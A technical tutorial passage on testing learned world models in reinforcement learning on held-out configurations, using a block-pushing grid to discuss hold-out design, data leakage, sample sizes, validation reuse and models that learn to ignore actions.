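# Testing learned world models on held-out configurations

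## What a world model is and what a held-out test asks of it

A world model is a learned function that predicts what will happen next in an environment when an agent takes a given action. Robots, game-playing programs and simulated agents use such models to predict the results of actions before taking them. World models are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by interacting with its environment. A robot that has practised pushing a block on one table will eventually find the block somewhere new, and its predictions must be accurate there too. A held-out test measures this accuracy by excluding some situations from training and comparing the model's predictions in them with what happens.

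A small example can illustrate the terms. An 8×8 grid holds an agent, a red block and a blue block, each in its own cell. The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the agent and the two blocks, so there are 64×63×62 = 249,984 possible states. An action is a move the agent can choose, here one step up, down, left or right. When a block is in the way, the agent pushes it one cell along if the cell beyond is free, and otherwise nothing moves. A transition is one recorded step, made up of a state, an action and the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as choosing at random. A reward is a number that scores a step for some task, such as 1 when the red block reaches a corner and 0 otherwise.

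*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a Markov decision process, in which the probability of the next state, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, depends only on the current state and action. A world model approximates $T$, which does not depend on the reward. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that this is useful because an agent with a model of the dynamics can keep the model and change the goal when the task changes, whereas an agent that has learned only a policy for one reward must start again.

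Most current world models have two parts, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for training and testing them, describe. An encoder compresses an observation $o_t$, such as a camera image, into a latent state $z_t$, a short list of numbers. A predictor takes the latent state and an action and returns the next latent state:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

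*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together on recorded images and actions, without rewards, to minimize the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latent states. This objective alone has a useless solution in which the encoder maps every image to the same point and the prediction is always perfect. A second term prevents this collapse by pushing the latent states to spread out. On the grid, the three positions can serve directly as the state, so almost no encoding is needed and nearly all the error comes from the predictor.

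Repeatedly feeding the predictor its own output produces a rollout, a chain of imagined transitions. Oh uses "trajectory" only for steps taken in the real environment.

### Planning with a model

Model-predictive control is the standard way to choose actions with a latent world model. To bring the grid into a given goal state, the agent runs the following loop.

1. Encode the current observation and the goal, giving $z_1$ and $z_g$.
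2. Draw a few hundred candidate action sequences at random, each of some fixed length $H$.
3. Roll the model forward along every candidate and score each one by how far the predicted final state lies from the goal, $C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest cost, shift the sampling towards them, and draw again for several rounds.
5. Carry out only the first few actions of the resulting plan, observe where they led, and return to step 1.

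Candidates are sampled at random because there are so many of them. With four moves and a length of ten, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. The search in steps 2 to 4 usually follows the cross-entropy method, which Maes and colleagues found re-implemented in at least five recent world-model projects. Their version for discrete actions keeps a probability for each move at each step of the plan, with all moves equally likely at the start. For example, if 24 of the 30 best candidates begin with a step to the right, the probability of "right" at that step rises from 0.25 to 0.8 for the next draw, without smoothing. Prediction errors accumulate along a rollout, so step 5 replans from fresh observations before the rollout gets too long.

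Most of the candidates in step 2 are sequences that the agent has never carried out, and many pass through states it has never visited. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) stresses that a planner uses the model outside its training distribution. The model's accuracy there therefore matters from the first planned move.

Control engineers worked this way long before anyone learned the model from data. Predictive control dates from the 1960s and 1970s and used equations or hand-built simulators as models. A 1978 paper on "model predictive heuristic control" applied it to industrial processes. Learned models entered reinforcement learning around 1990 with Jürgen Schmidhuber's recurrent networks, followed by Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991), which combined learning, planning and acting in one system. PILCO (2011) learned dynamics over a handful of physical variables,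 and by 2017 Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine had robots planning with a network that predicted video frames. David Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) modelled the environment in a compact latent space. PlaNet (2019) planned in a latent space, and the Dreamer systems that followed trained whole policies inside rollouts. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a ready-made image encoder, learned only the predictor, and planned towards goal images without a reward. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 followed in 2025, and LeWorldModel (2026) reduced the approach to 15 million parameters on a single graphics processor. *CARE-WM* (November 2026) addresses a mismatch in that approach, in which the predictor receives encoded real observations during training but its own predictions during planning.

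### One model, many configurations

A configuration is one setting of whatever can vary between episodes, an episode being a single run from a start to a reset. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, write it as a parameter $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$. The environment takes a value of $\theta$ at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end, so the transition function becomes

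$$T_\theta(s, a) = T_\Theta(s, a, \theta).$$

Each $\theta$ yields an ordinary environment, and a single world model has to cover all of them. Rigter and colleagues give two reasons for using one model. It can use its memory to infer $\theta$ from what the agent has observed so far in the episode, and experience from one setting can carry over to similar ones.

In the 2021 survey's formalism, the parameter $\theta$ may set the starting state, the dynamics, the reward or the appearance of the scene, and the agent may or may not be able to see it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses $\theta$ for physical properties such as gravity or friction, which are hidden from the agent, and draws its training and test values from two separate distributions. The *stable-worldmodel* platform sets colours, sizes or friction at the reset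 and then holds them constant, so a failure points to a lasting change in the environment rather than to variation between frames.

On the grid, $\theta$ is only the starting placement. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, study policies in environments of this type and point out that episodes with different starts can still share states later on. They call a state reachable if some sequence of actions from a training start leads to it with non-zero probability. A new background colour is unreachable, because no action repaints the background. But every step the agent takes turns one block placement into another, so a placement missing from the list of training starts can turn up in the training data halfway through an episode. A learner that had memorised all the reachable states would then appear to generalise perfectly, as Weltevrede and colleagues observe of policies.

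Some pushes on the grid also cannot be undone. The agent can push but not pull, so until the reset, a block that touches a wall stays against that wall and a block in a corner cannot move. An experimenter who starts every training episode with the red block at the edge makes most placements unreachable, perhaps without noticing.

### Learned dynamics or memorised situations

A lookup table that stores every transition the agent has recorded would have zero error on the training episodes, because the grid is deterministic. A model that had learned the pushing rule would also have zero error, so training error cannot distinguish the two, however many episodes are recorded. They differ on placements outside the record, for which the table has no entry.

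Neural networks interpolate between the cases they have seen, so retrieving the nearest stored case is a better stand-in for memorisation than using a strict lookup table. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) built such a memoriser for a simulated pendulum. It finds the stored observation closest to the current one, returns what followed it, and repeats. They compared it with TD-MPC2, a latent world model, on a skill score where 1 means the predicted path matches the true one exactly and 0 is the score for predicting no motion. Over five steps the memoriser scored 0.465 and the trained model 0.60; over ten steps the scores were 0.277 and 0.577. By 25 steps the trained model's score had fallen to about zero.

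The gap at ten steps is evidence that the model had learned something beyond its stored cases. At five steps, a memoriser with access to only a quarter of the recorded experience scored more than three quarters as high as the model, so a good short-range score on familiar configurations is weak evidence of such learning. Francisco and colleagues also nudged the pendulum's state, both inside the model and in the simulator, and compared the responses. Ten steps later, the model's response was further from the simulator's than a prediction of no response would have been. That result depends on reading the model's latent state through a linear map, which could miss dynamics that the network encodes in some other way.

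Shortcuts, which are regularities that hold in the training data and fail elsewhere, lie somewhere between memorising and learning the rule. An obvious shortcut in the grid is to predict that blocks never move. Over all placements and all four moves, the agent steps towards an occupied cell in one case out of 36, and a block shifts in only 2.3 per cent of cases. A model using this shortcut gets both blocks' positions right 97.7 per cent of the time without any knowledge of pushing.

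Benchmarks that stay close to the training data fail to expose such models. Maes and colleagues make this complaint in *stable-worldmodel* and add that the data may lack the behaviours or configurations that bring objects into contact. They tested models on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. Changing only the colour of the canvas cut LeWorldModel's planning success from 50.8 to 6 per cent, although the physics stayed the same. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports failures even when every state and action is familiar and only their combination is new. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that their model's success fell from 0.90 on ordinary Push-T to 0.34 on a variant with unfamiliar object shapes. The drop was smaller, from 0.96 to 0.82, in tests that put walls and doors in new places.

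A common summary is the generalisation gap, the average error on held-out cases minus the average error on training cases. The 2021 survey advises against relying on it alone. A model that guesses at random everywhere has a gap of zero, and an easy held-out set can hide a weakness. Reports therefore need to give the held-out error as well as the gap.

### The block-pushing test

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, ran the published test most similar to the grid test. It uses five distinguishable blocks on a 5×5 grid, which gives about 6.4 million states, and each action moves one block directly unless another block or the edge is in the way. They trained on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, collected with a random policy, and tested on 10,000 separate episodes of ten steps. A model built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct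 its input image, identified the correct next state 98.7 per cent of the time, but after a ten-step rollout it identified the correct state only 6.5 per cent of the time. Their proposed model, which gives each object its own latent state, still scored 99.9 per cent after ten steps.

They could leave the separation of training and test largely to chance, because 100,000 training steps visit at most 1.6 per cent of 6.4 million states. On the 8×8 grid, the same number of steps could cover 40 per cent of the placements, so the experimenter has to enforce the separation.

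Before exploration begins, the experimenter reserves a set of placements and never starts an episode from them. The agent then explores without any reward, either by moving randomly or by seeking out transitions its model predicts badly, and the model trains on the transitions collected so far. At regular intervals, say every 10,000 transitions, the experimenter saves a frozen copy of the model. Each copy predicts the result of all four moves from every reserved placement, and the simulator provides the correct results for comparison.

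The agent will still occasionally enter reserved placements. Removing those placements from the test would shrink it from one snapshot to the next and leave mostly the ones that are hard to reach. It is better to delete every transition that enters or leaves a reserved placement from the training data, so that all snapshots are tested on the same placements.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) offers a precedent for the snapshots. It follows a real robot learning to push a block and scores each saved model only on episodes collected after that model was saved. The error in the predicted reward grew from 7 per cent of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead to 43 per cent at seven steps. Scoring on later episodes guarantees that the model has not trained on them, but they can still include placements it has trained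 on, and on a grid this small they would keep doing so.

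## Choosing the configurations to hold out, and how many

Reserving placements before exploration begins ensures that the model trains on none of them. The experimenter still has to decide which placements to reserve, and how many. A model can score well on one held-out set and badly on another from the same grid, so the choice of placements largely determines what the score means.

1. List the factors that can differ between episodes, with the values each can take.
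2. Choose the kind of novelty to test, and select held-out values that produce it.
3. Assign whole configurations to training or to the hold-out, together with every transition that belongs to them.
4. Before training starts, divide the held-out configurations into a validation set, for choosing between models, and a test set, for the final report.

### Listing what can vary

On the grid, the list starts with the cells that the agent and the two blocks occupy. It should also include the number of blocks, the size of the grid and the pushing rule, which have stayed fixed so far but may be changed by a later user of the model.

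Some simulators come with a list of factors to vary. *stable-worldmodel-v1*, the first release of a platform by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), gives each environment between 6 and 17 controllable factors of appearance, geometry and physics, which the experimenter can fix or randomize. In *ToyBlocks*, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, a robot arm pushes, flips and stacks blocks, and block size and table height change from scene to scene.

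Other environments build each episode from a random seed, a single number that determines every choice. Procgen, a set of arcade games, works this way, and its standard protocol trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Robert Kirk and colleagues point out that seeds have no structure, so the experimenter can choose only how many to train on. Different seeds can also produce the same configuration. If 10,000 training seeds each place the agent and blocks at random on the 8×8 grid, about 4 per cent of new seeds will repeat a training placement. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some details from seeds and let the experimenter control the factors of interest.

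The list should also record which part of the environment each factor changes. For example, new friction changes the true transition function, but a new starting placement does not. Kirk and colleagues list the starting state, dynamics, reward and appearance. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the mechanism that turns a policy into actions. In its grid experiments, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues found that the ranking of learning methods varied with the part that changed, and they conclude that strong performance under one change does not establish robustness to another.

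### Four kinds of novelty

| Kind | What is new in the held-out configurations | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Values between those in training | Placements drawn at random from the whole grid |
| New combination | Values that training contains separately but never together | Both blocks in the right half |
| Extrapolation | Values beyond the trained range | A third block |
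| Changed rules | A different effect of the same action | The agent can push two blocks in a row |

The first three kinds follow Kirk and colleagues, who illustrate them with friction and gravity. In their training set, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is interpolation. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is a new combination, and friction 1.1 with gravity 1.5 is extrapolation.

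The paper defines the region of new combinations as the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. That definition does not fit the paper's example, where the hull is the triangle in which the two values sum to at least 1.5, so 0.5 with 0.5 lies outside it. A better definition is the box formed by the training range of each value, which corresponds to the "product of marginal training supports" in *AnyGoal*.

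Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest, new combinations harder and extrapolation hardest. Factors such as object type have no order, so no value lies between a bowl and a pen. An unseen type is therefore extrapolation, and Kirk and colleagues rank it as the hardest case. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a robot manipulation benchmark, adds an intermediate step, new objects from familiar classes. Of its 138 household objects, 48 appear in training, 43 are in this intermediate group and 47 belong to new classes.

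**Interpolation.** A configuration can be new and still test very little. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent trained with goals on only the black squares of a chessboard. A goal on a white square is new, but the agent can reach it by interpolating between what it learned for the neighbouring black squares. The paper therefore places its test goals and obstacles towards the edges of the map. *OneWorld* (2026) varies two physical factors. Its held-out worlds use intermediate values of both factors that never occur in training, and they also start from new initial states. An error could therefore come from the new physics or the new initial states, and separating the two requires a second test with new initial states under familiar physics.

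New combinations differ a good deal from one another, as Gangloff and Hůla (2026) found with Sudoku-like puzzles on a 6×6 grid in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*. The puzzles have no actions or time, so the result applies to world models only by analogy. Each puzzle world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49 to a fixed base, and one model trains on 500 such worlds. A model that received a symbolic description of the active rules solved 99.2 per cent of new puzzles in familiar worlds and 98.5 per cent in worlds whose full combination of rules was new.

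Gangloff and Hůla then divided the pool into two groups and removed every training world that mixed them. On worlds that combined rules from both groups, accuracy fell to 67.6 per cent, while a model with no information about the rules scored 63.1 per cent. A set of three values can be new even when training contains every pair within it, and the high score came from this easier kind of test. The experimenter should therefore check whether training contains the pairs of values in a test configuration, as well as the complete configuration.

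One way to test extrapolation is to hold out the end of a range, as *DreamSAC* (2026) does with the top 20 per cent of a set of physical parameters. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on ropes 2.0 to 2.8 metres long and tested it on ropes of 3.1 metres. Its error on moving pixels rose almost fivefold, from 0.00261 to 0.01286. A test outside the training range is not always harder, though. In the paper's cube-pushing environment, the held-out episodes use table corners or more cubes than in training, yet the same error fell from 0.01143 to 0.00747.

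Their sand-pushing environment shows why papers should report the exact held-out values. The main text describes an increase in the number of particles, but the appendix mentions only new random seeds, which would make it a test of interpolation. The width of the trained range also matters. Kirk and colleagues expect better results on a new number of objects when the number has already varied in training. By that reasoning, a model trained on both one and two blocks has a better chance with three than a model trained only on two.

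When a held-out configuration changes the rules, the model needs some way to find out which rule applies. If the agent can now push two blocks in a row, the current placement doesn't show this. A model that predicts from the placement alone will be wrong whenever the old and new rules give different outcomes, however well it learned the old one. A fairer test trains the model on several rules and lets it observe a few transitions from the episode before it predicts.

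Gangloff and Hůla measured how much training on related rules helps by holding out rules that link two columns by a fixed offset. The model with the symbolic description solved 79.0 per cent of puzzles when training included other column rules, and 34.6 per cent when it included none. In the second case, a model without any description solved 52.1 per cent, so describing an unfamiliar rule lowered accuracy.

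Testing on several hold-outs of increasing difficulty helps to locate where a model starts to fail. Maes and colleagues test planning on expert episodes from training, held-out expert episodes, episodes from a random policy, and random-policy episodes in which every factor varies, with 256 trajectories at each level.

### Three hold-outs on the grid

Holding out a random 20 per cent of the 249,984 placements, or about 50,000, tests interpolation. The outcome of pushing the blue block depends only on the agent, the blue block and the cell beyond it. For a typical push, the red block could be in any of 61 cells without changing the outcome, and about 49 of those 61 placements remain in the training set. A model can therefore predict most held-out pushes from nearly identical ones in training.

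To test a new combination, the experimenter can reserve every placement with both blocks in the right half. The red block then has 32 possible cells, the blue block has 31, and the agent can stand in any of the 62 that remain:

$$32 \times 31 \times 62 = 61{,}504$$

This is 24.6 per cent of all placements. In the other 188,480, the red and blue blocks each still appear in every cell of the grid. Those placements are enough for a model that treats each block separately to learn ordinary pushes, but not for one that ties its predictions to particular pairs of cells.

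Adding a third block tests extrapolation. It multiplies the number of placements by 61, to 15,249,024, and none of them occurs in training. The model must read images or a variable-length list of objects, because a network whose input is a fixed list of three positions cannot accept a fourth.

The three hold-outs also differ in how much training data they remove. Deleting transitions that enter reserved placements removes more data when those placements are scattered across the grid. With the random hold-out, about 17 per cent of the transitions that begin in a training placement end in a reserved one. With the right-half hold-out, a transition enters the reserved region only when the agent pushes the second block across the middle line, which happens in 496 of 753,920 combinations of training placement and move.

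In a random hold-out, far fewer steps cross between training and held-out configurations if the experimenter reserves block arrangements instead of full placements. There are 64×63 = 4,032 ways to place the two blocks, and each arrangement comes with 62 agent positions. The arrangement changes only when the agent pushes a block, so most steps stay on one side of the split.

### Splitting by configuration

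Suppose the experimenter skips step 3, pools 100,000 recorded transitions and puts a random 20 per cent of them in the test set. Within an episode, each transition ends in the state where the next one begins. The chance that both neighbours of a test transition are also in the test set is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. The other 96 per cent of test transitions have a training example one step away, usually with both blocks in the same cells. Some have an exact copy in training, because an agent that steps into a wall twice in a row records the same transition twice.

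Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, call this leakage, meaning that the training data contain information about particular test cases that the model would not have in use. They distinguish it from distribution shift, in which test cases come from another area or type and the training data contain no such information about them. Leakage lowers the measured error, while shift raises it. They measured both effects on models that predict ships' paths. When the same ships appeared in the training and test data, the error one hour ahead fell by 23 to 30 per cent for models that read absolute positions, and by 62 to 67 per cent for a version with 57 million parameters. It fell by at most 9 per cent when positions were given relative to the ship's last report.

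Holding out a region raised the error of the absolute-position models to 5–8 times that of a baseline that assumes constant speed and direction. The relative-position version stayed within 1.2 times the baseline's error. A grid model that reads offsets between agent and blocks would probably have a similar advantage on the right-half hold-out, so a report should state how the model receives positions.

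Leakage can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a world model's encoding of a single image reveals how fast things are moving, using a linear probe, a simple regression from the encoding to the true velocity. With the data split by frame, the probe appeared to explain about 86 per cent of the variation in velocity, but only because neighbouring frames fell on opposite sides of the split. With a split by episode, probes on four released models explained none of it, although probes for position on the same encodings worked well.

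Splitting by time within an episode removes only part of the leakage. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) compares three splits for a network that separates surface colour from shading. The quality score was 17.65 decibels with a random split of frames, 17.28 when the test frames came later in the same scenes, and 16.16 when the test scenes were new. Splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the score, because materials and lighting persist through a scene.

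Rollout tests need the same care, since ten-step windows that start one step apart share nine of their transitions. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) deals with this overlap by assigning whole sequences to either training or test. At most one sequence is divided between the two, and its test portion is a single unbroken stretch.

A split by episode may not test the kind of novelty the experimenter wants. *LeHami* (2026), a world model for pendulums, splits episodes 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets and checks that no episode appears twice. Each rod length contributes equally to all three sets. The test set shares no frames with the others, but it measures prediction for new episodes with familiar rods. Testing new rods would require holding out entire rod lengths.

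Information can also leak between training and test data when the episodes are split perfectly. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found that structures fitted before the split can carry information across it. In a latent world model, the obvious candidate is an encoder trained on images from every configuration, including the reserved ones. Averages used to rescale the inputs can leak information in the same way. Both the encoder and the averages should be fitted on the training data alone.

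### How many configurations to test

On the grid, the experimenter can measure prediction error without sampling, because the simulator can quickly run all four moves from all 61,504 right-half placements, a total of 246,016 transitions. Planning trials take longer, and most environments have too many configurations to enumerate, so in those cases the experimenter tests a sample.

The example evaluation in *stable-worldmodel-v1* runs 50 episodes. Suppose that the planner reaches its goal in 40 of 50 held-out configurations. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with this result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ configurations, it is

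$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 50$, the interval runs from 67 to 89 per cent. The same success rate in 200 configurations gives 74 to 85 per cent, and in 800 it gives 77 to 83 per cent. Halving the width takes about four times as many configurations.

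Detecting rare failures also requires large samples. If the planner fails completely in 1 per cent of configurations, a sample of 50 has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. The experimenter needs 299 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Two models should be tested on the same configurations, because the comparison then depends only on the cases where their results differ. Suppose one model succeeds in 40 of 50 configurations and a second succeeds in 45 of the same 50. The strongest evidence for the second model would be five configurations where only it succeeds and none where only the first does. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all five differences would favour the same model 6 per cent of the time. Fifty configurations are therefore too few to establish a ten-point difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

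These calculations count configurations, and counting time steps instead is a mistake. *FLINT* (2026), a system that predicts which ground a vehicle can cross, has 104,083 training and validation frames, but they come from only 49 drives, so its 15 per cent validation share amounts to about seven drives. Frames from one drive show much the same terrain, so predictions on them tend to be right or wrong together.

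A standard correction from survey sampling makes this precise. With $n$ configurations of $m$ steps each, the effective number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between configurations. As an illustration, 50 configurations of 100 steps give 5,000 predictions. If 80 per cent are right and $\rho = 0.3$, the effective number is about 163. The interval is then roughly six points on either side, whereas treating all 5,000 as independent gives about one point. Longer episodes barely help, since the effective number can never exceed 50/0.3, or about 167.

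Training adds a second source of variation, because runs of the same method with different random seeds start from different weights and produce different models. Gangloff and Hůla trained each of their models with four seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 points on new combinations of rules and 5.5 points on pairings absent from training. Scores vary more between seeds on the harder kinds of novelty, so those tests need more seeds.

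With four seeds and a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the standard error is 2.75 points. Because there are so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval uses a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96, which gives a range of 59 to 76 per cent around the model's 67.6. The baseline's 63.1 falls inside that range, so the seeds alone do not establish that the description helped there. For their main comparison, Gangloff and Hůla also computed a confidence interval by resampling whole test worlds, which treats each world, rather than each puzzle, as the independent unit.

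Adding test configurations cannot make up for missing seeds. If the same configurations defeat every seed, the standard error of the average success rate over $K$ seeds and $N$ configurations is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For example, with a standard deviation of five points between seeds, four seeds, 200 configurations and a success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is 3.8 points. With 800 configurations it falls to 2.9 points, and it stays above 2.5 however many configurations are added, unless the number of seeds also increases.

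### Reusing the validation set

Each choice between models based on validation scores makes later scores on the same set less trustworthy. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true success rate of 80 per cent, and an experimenter tries each on the same 50 validation configurations. A single version has a 4.8 per cent chance of succeeding in 45 or more. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version does so is 63 per cent. The experimenter would pick that version and believe its success rate is 90 per cent.

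Statisticians can correct for this when the full list of models exists in advance. Tuning is harder to correct for, because each new version depends on how earlier ones scored. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) study this adaptive case in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, and cite tuning training settings, deciding when to stop training and competition leaderboards as common examples.

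Part of their analysis counts how much information the held-out data have given away. If the experimenter has received only $k$ yes-or-no answers, there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers, and so at most $2^k$ models that the tuning could have led to. The chance of a misleading result grows by at most the same factor. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of validation configurations that keeps the measured success rate within $\tau$ of the true one, except with probability $\beta$:

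$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\beta) + k \ln 2}{2\tau^2}$$

For a margin of ten points and $\beta = 0.05$, testing a single model chosen in advance requires 185 configurations. After 20 yes-or-no answers, the requirement rises to 878. These numbers are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary tuning usually overfits less, but they show why a validation set of 50 quickly becomes unreliable with reuse.

Dwork and colleagues propose two ways to reveal less about the held-out data. One, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the algorithm returns the held-out average with calibrated noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the analyst does not overfit too often. The guarantee assumes independent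 samples, which is another reason to measure that size in configurations, not steps.

Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy reaches a given level. It relies on most answers being the expected one, since expected answers reveal little. In the example above, if at most three of the 20 answers are surprising, there are 1,351 possible sequences of answers, and the number of configurations needed falls from 878 to 545. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, describes a related method by Blum and Hardt for keeping competition leaderboards accurate. That method's guarantee also depends on the record of answers being short.

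With a simulator, a simpler remedy is to draw fresh validation configurations after every few rounds of tuning. The right-half hold-out is large enough for this if the experimenter splits it by block arrangement. Its 61,504 placements contain only 992 arrangements of the two blocks, each with 62 positions for the agent. Assigning placements at random would put nearly every arrangement in both the validation and the test set, so tuning on the validation set would amount to tuning on the test set. Assigning whole arrangements, for instance 496 to each set, avoids this overlap.

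The test set should be used only once, after all choices are final. This is easy to overlook when testing on familiar worlds, the least demanding test. Gangloff and Hůla selected the best version of each model on puzzles from 50 training worlds and reported the familiar-world score on the same puzzles, so that score of 99.2 per cent may be slightly too high. Their harder tests used separate worlds. Other researchers can also tune on a public benchmark's test set, so *SO-101 Bench* keeps 37 of its 47 new-class objects private. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had publish a split manifest, a file that assigns every example to training, validation or test, so that anyone can check a reported score on the same split.

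## Testing new combinations of familiar objects, positions and actions

The right-half hold-out tests new pairs of familiar block positions. An experimenter can also test new pairs of situation and action, using moves that the training data never contain in those situations. This matters most for models trained on recordings of an expert, meaning a person or program that already does the task well. Suppose an expert on the grid always makes the same move in the same placement. A complete record of its behaviour could contain all 249,984 placements and all four moves, but only a quarter of the 999,936 pairs of placement and move. A planner compares moves, so it also needs predictions for the other three quarters.

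### The combinatorial gap

*AnyGoal*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives these missing pairs a formal definition. It writes the state as $K$ factors, such as the position of each object, and pools all time steps of the training episodes. The joint training support is the set of complete combinations that occur:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}} = \bigcup_{t=0}^{H-1} \text{supp}_{p_{\text{tr}}}(Z_{1,t}, \ldots, Z_{K,t}, A_t)$$

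Here $\text{supp}$ means the set of values that a distribution can produce. Each factor also has its own support $\mathcal{Z}_k^{\text{tr}}$, and the actions have $\mathcal{A}^{\text{tr}}$. The product of these separate supports contains every combination of familiar values:

$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{Z}_k^{\text{tr}}\Big) \times \mathcal{A}^{\text{tr}}$$

The combinatorial gap $\mathcal{C}^{\times} \setminus \mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$ is the set of combinations in the product that are missing from training. A valid test uses only combinations in $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$, includes some outside $\mathcal{C}^{\text{tr}}$, and keeps the rules of the environment unchanged.

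On the grid, the product has 64³ × 4 = 1,048,576 combinations of placement and move. The experimenter has to remove the 48,640 in which two objects share a cell, since that cannot happen. If training covers everything else outside the right-half hold-out, the gap is the 246,016 pairs of a reserved placement and a move.

The experimenter can also control the size of the gap. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), a study of image models, reserves 20 per cent of object combinations for testing and trains on smaller and smaller subsets of the rest. The right-half hold-out allows the same design, because training has 3,040 arrangements of the two blocks and as few as 64 of them can put each block in every cell at least once.

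With continuous positions nobody can count combinations, so *AnyGoal* estimates the supports from samples. It applies three checks to each factor:

- **Range.** Each coordinate must lie between the smallest and largest training values. The main text requires this of all test samples, the appendix of 99 per cent. Angles skip this check, because where a circle starts is arbitrary.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** This is the distance from the training mean $\mu$, scaled by the covariance $\Sigma$, with $d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. At least 95 per cent of test samples must fall below the 99th percentile of the training distances.
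- **Density.** A smoothed histogram of the training data estimates how common each value is. At least 95 per cent of test samples must be more common than the rarest 1 per cent of training samples.

The density check catches what the other two can miss, such as a position inside a wall with familiar positions on both sides. All the benchmark's tests pass, some narrowly. In one, 95.7 per cent of samples for a single arm joint met the distance criterion. The 5 per cent tolerance applies to each factor separately, so more than 5 per cent of samples can stray on at least one factor.

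A further measurement checks that the test combinations are rare in training. The action and all state factors are joined into one vector, and the density of such vectors is estimated from the training data. The score is the share of test vectors whose density is above the 1st percentile of training densities, so a low score means that most test combinations lie where training data is very sparse. The vector has 4 numbers in the simplest environment and 33 in the most complex, where the score is only a rough guide because density estimates become unreliable with that many dimensions.

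### How a model learns to ignore the action

A world model receives the action as an input, but expert data may give it no reason to use it.

1. The expert chooses its action by looking at the state, following some policy $\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. The recordings therefore show the environment only under the expert's choices, $T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$.
3. If the expert has a single action for each state, $a = \pi(s)$, a model can predict $T(s, \pi(s))$ whatever action it receives. It matches every recorded transition and has zero training error.
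4. A planner then supplies a different action, and the model returns the result of the expert's action instead.

Testing the model on additional expert recordings would not reveal the fault, but testing two actions from the same state would if those actions have different effects. The model makes the same prediction for both.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) proves a similar result for models that predict whether a robot's attempt will succeed. When the data contain one action per state, every predictor that uses the action has a counterpart that ignores it and fits equally well. The proof does not show which of these predictors training will find. Even random exploration meets the one-action condition when positions are continuous, because a state almost never recurs exactly. A network can probably learn to ignore the action more easily from expert data, because an expert's action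 is a simple function of the state, whereas a random agent's actions would have to be memorised one by one.

The cost of ignoring the action has a lower limit, which *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) derives. For a history $h$ and candidate actions drawn from $\rho$, the limit is

$$I_\rho = \sum_a \rho(a \mid h)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_a(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, T_\rho(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

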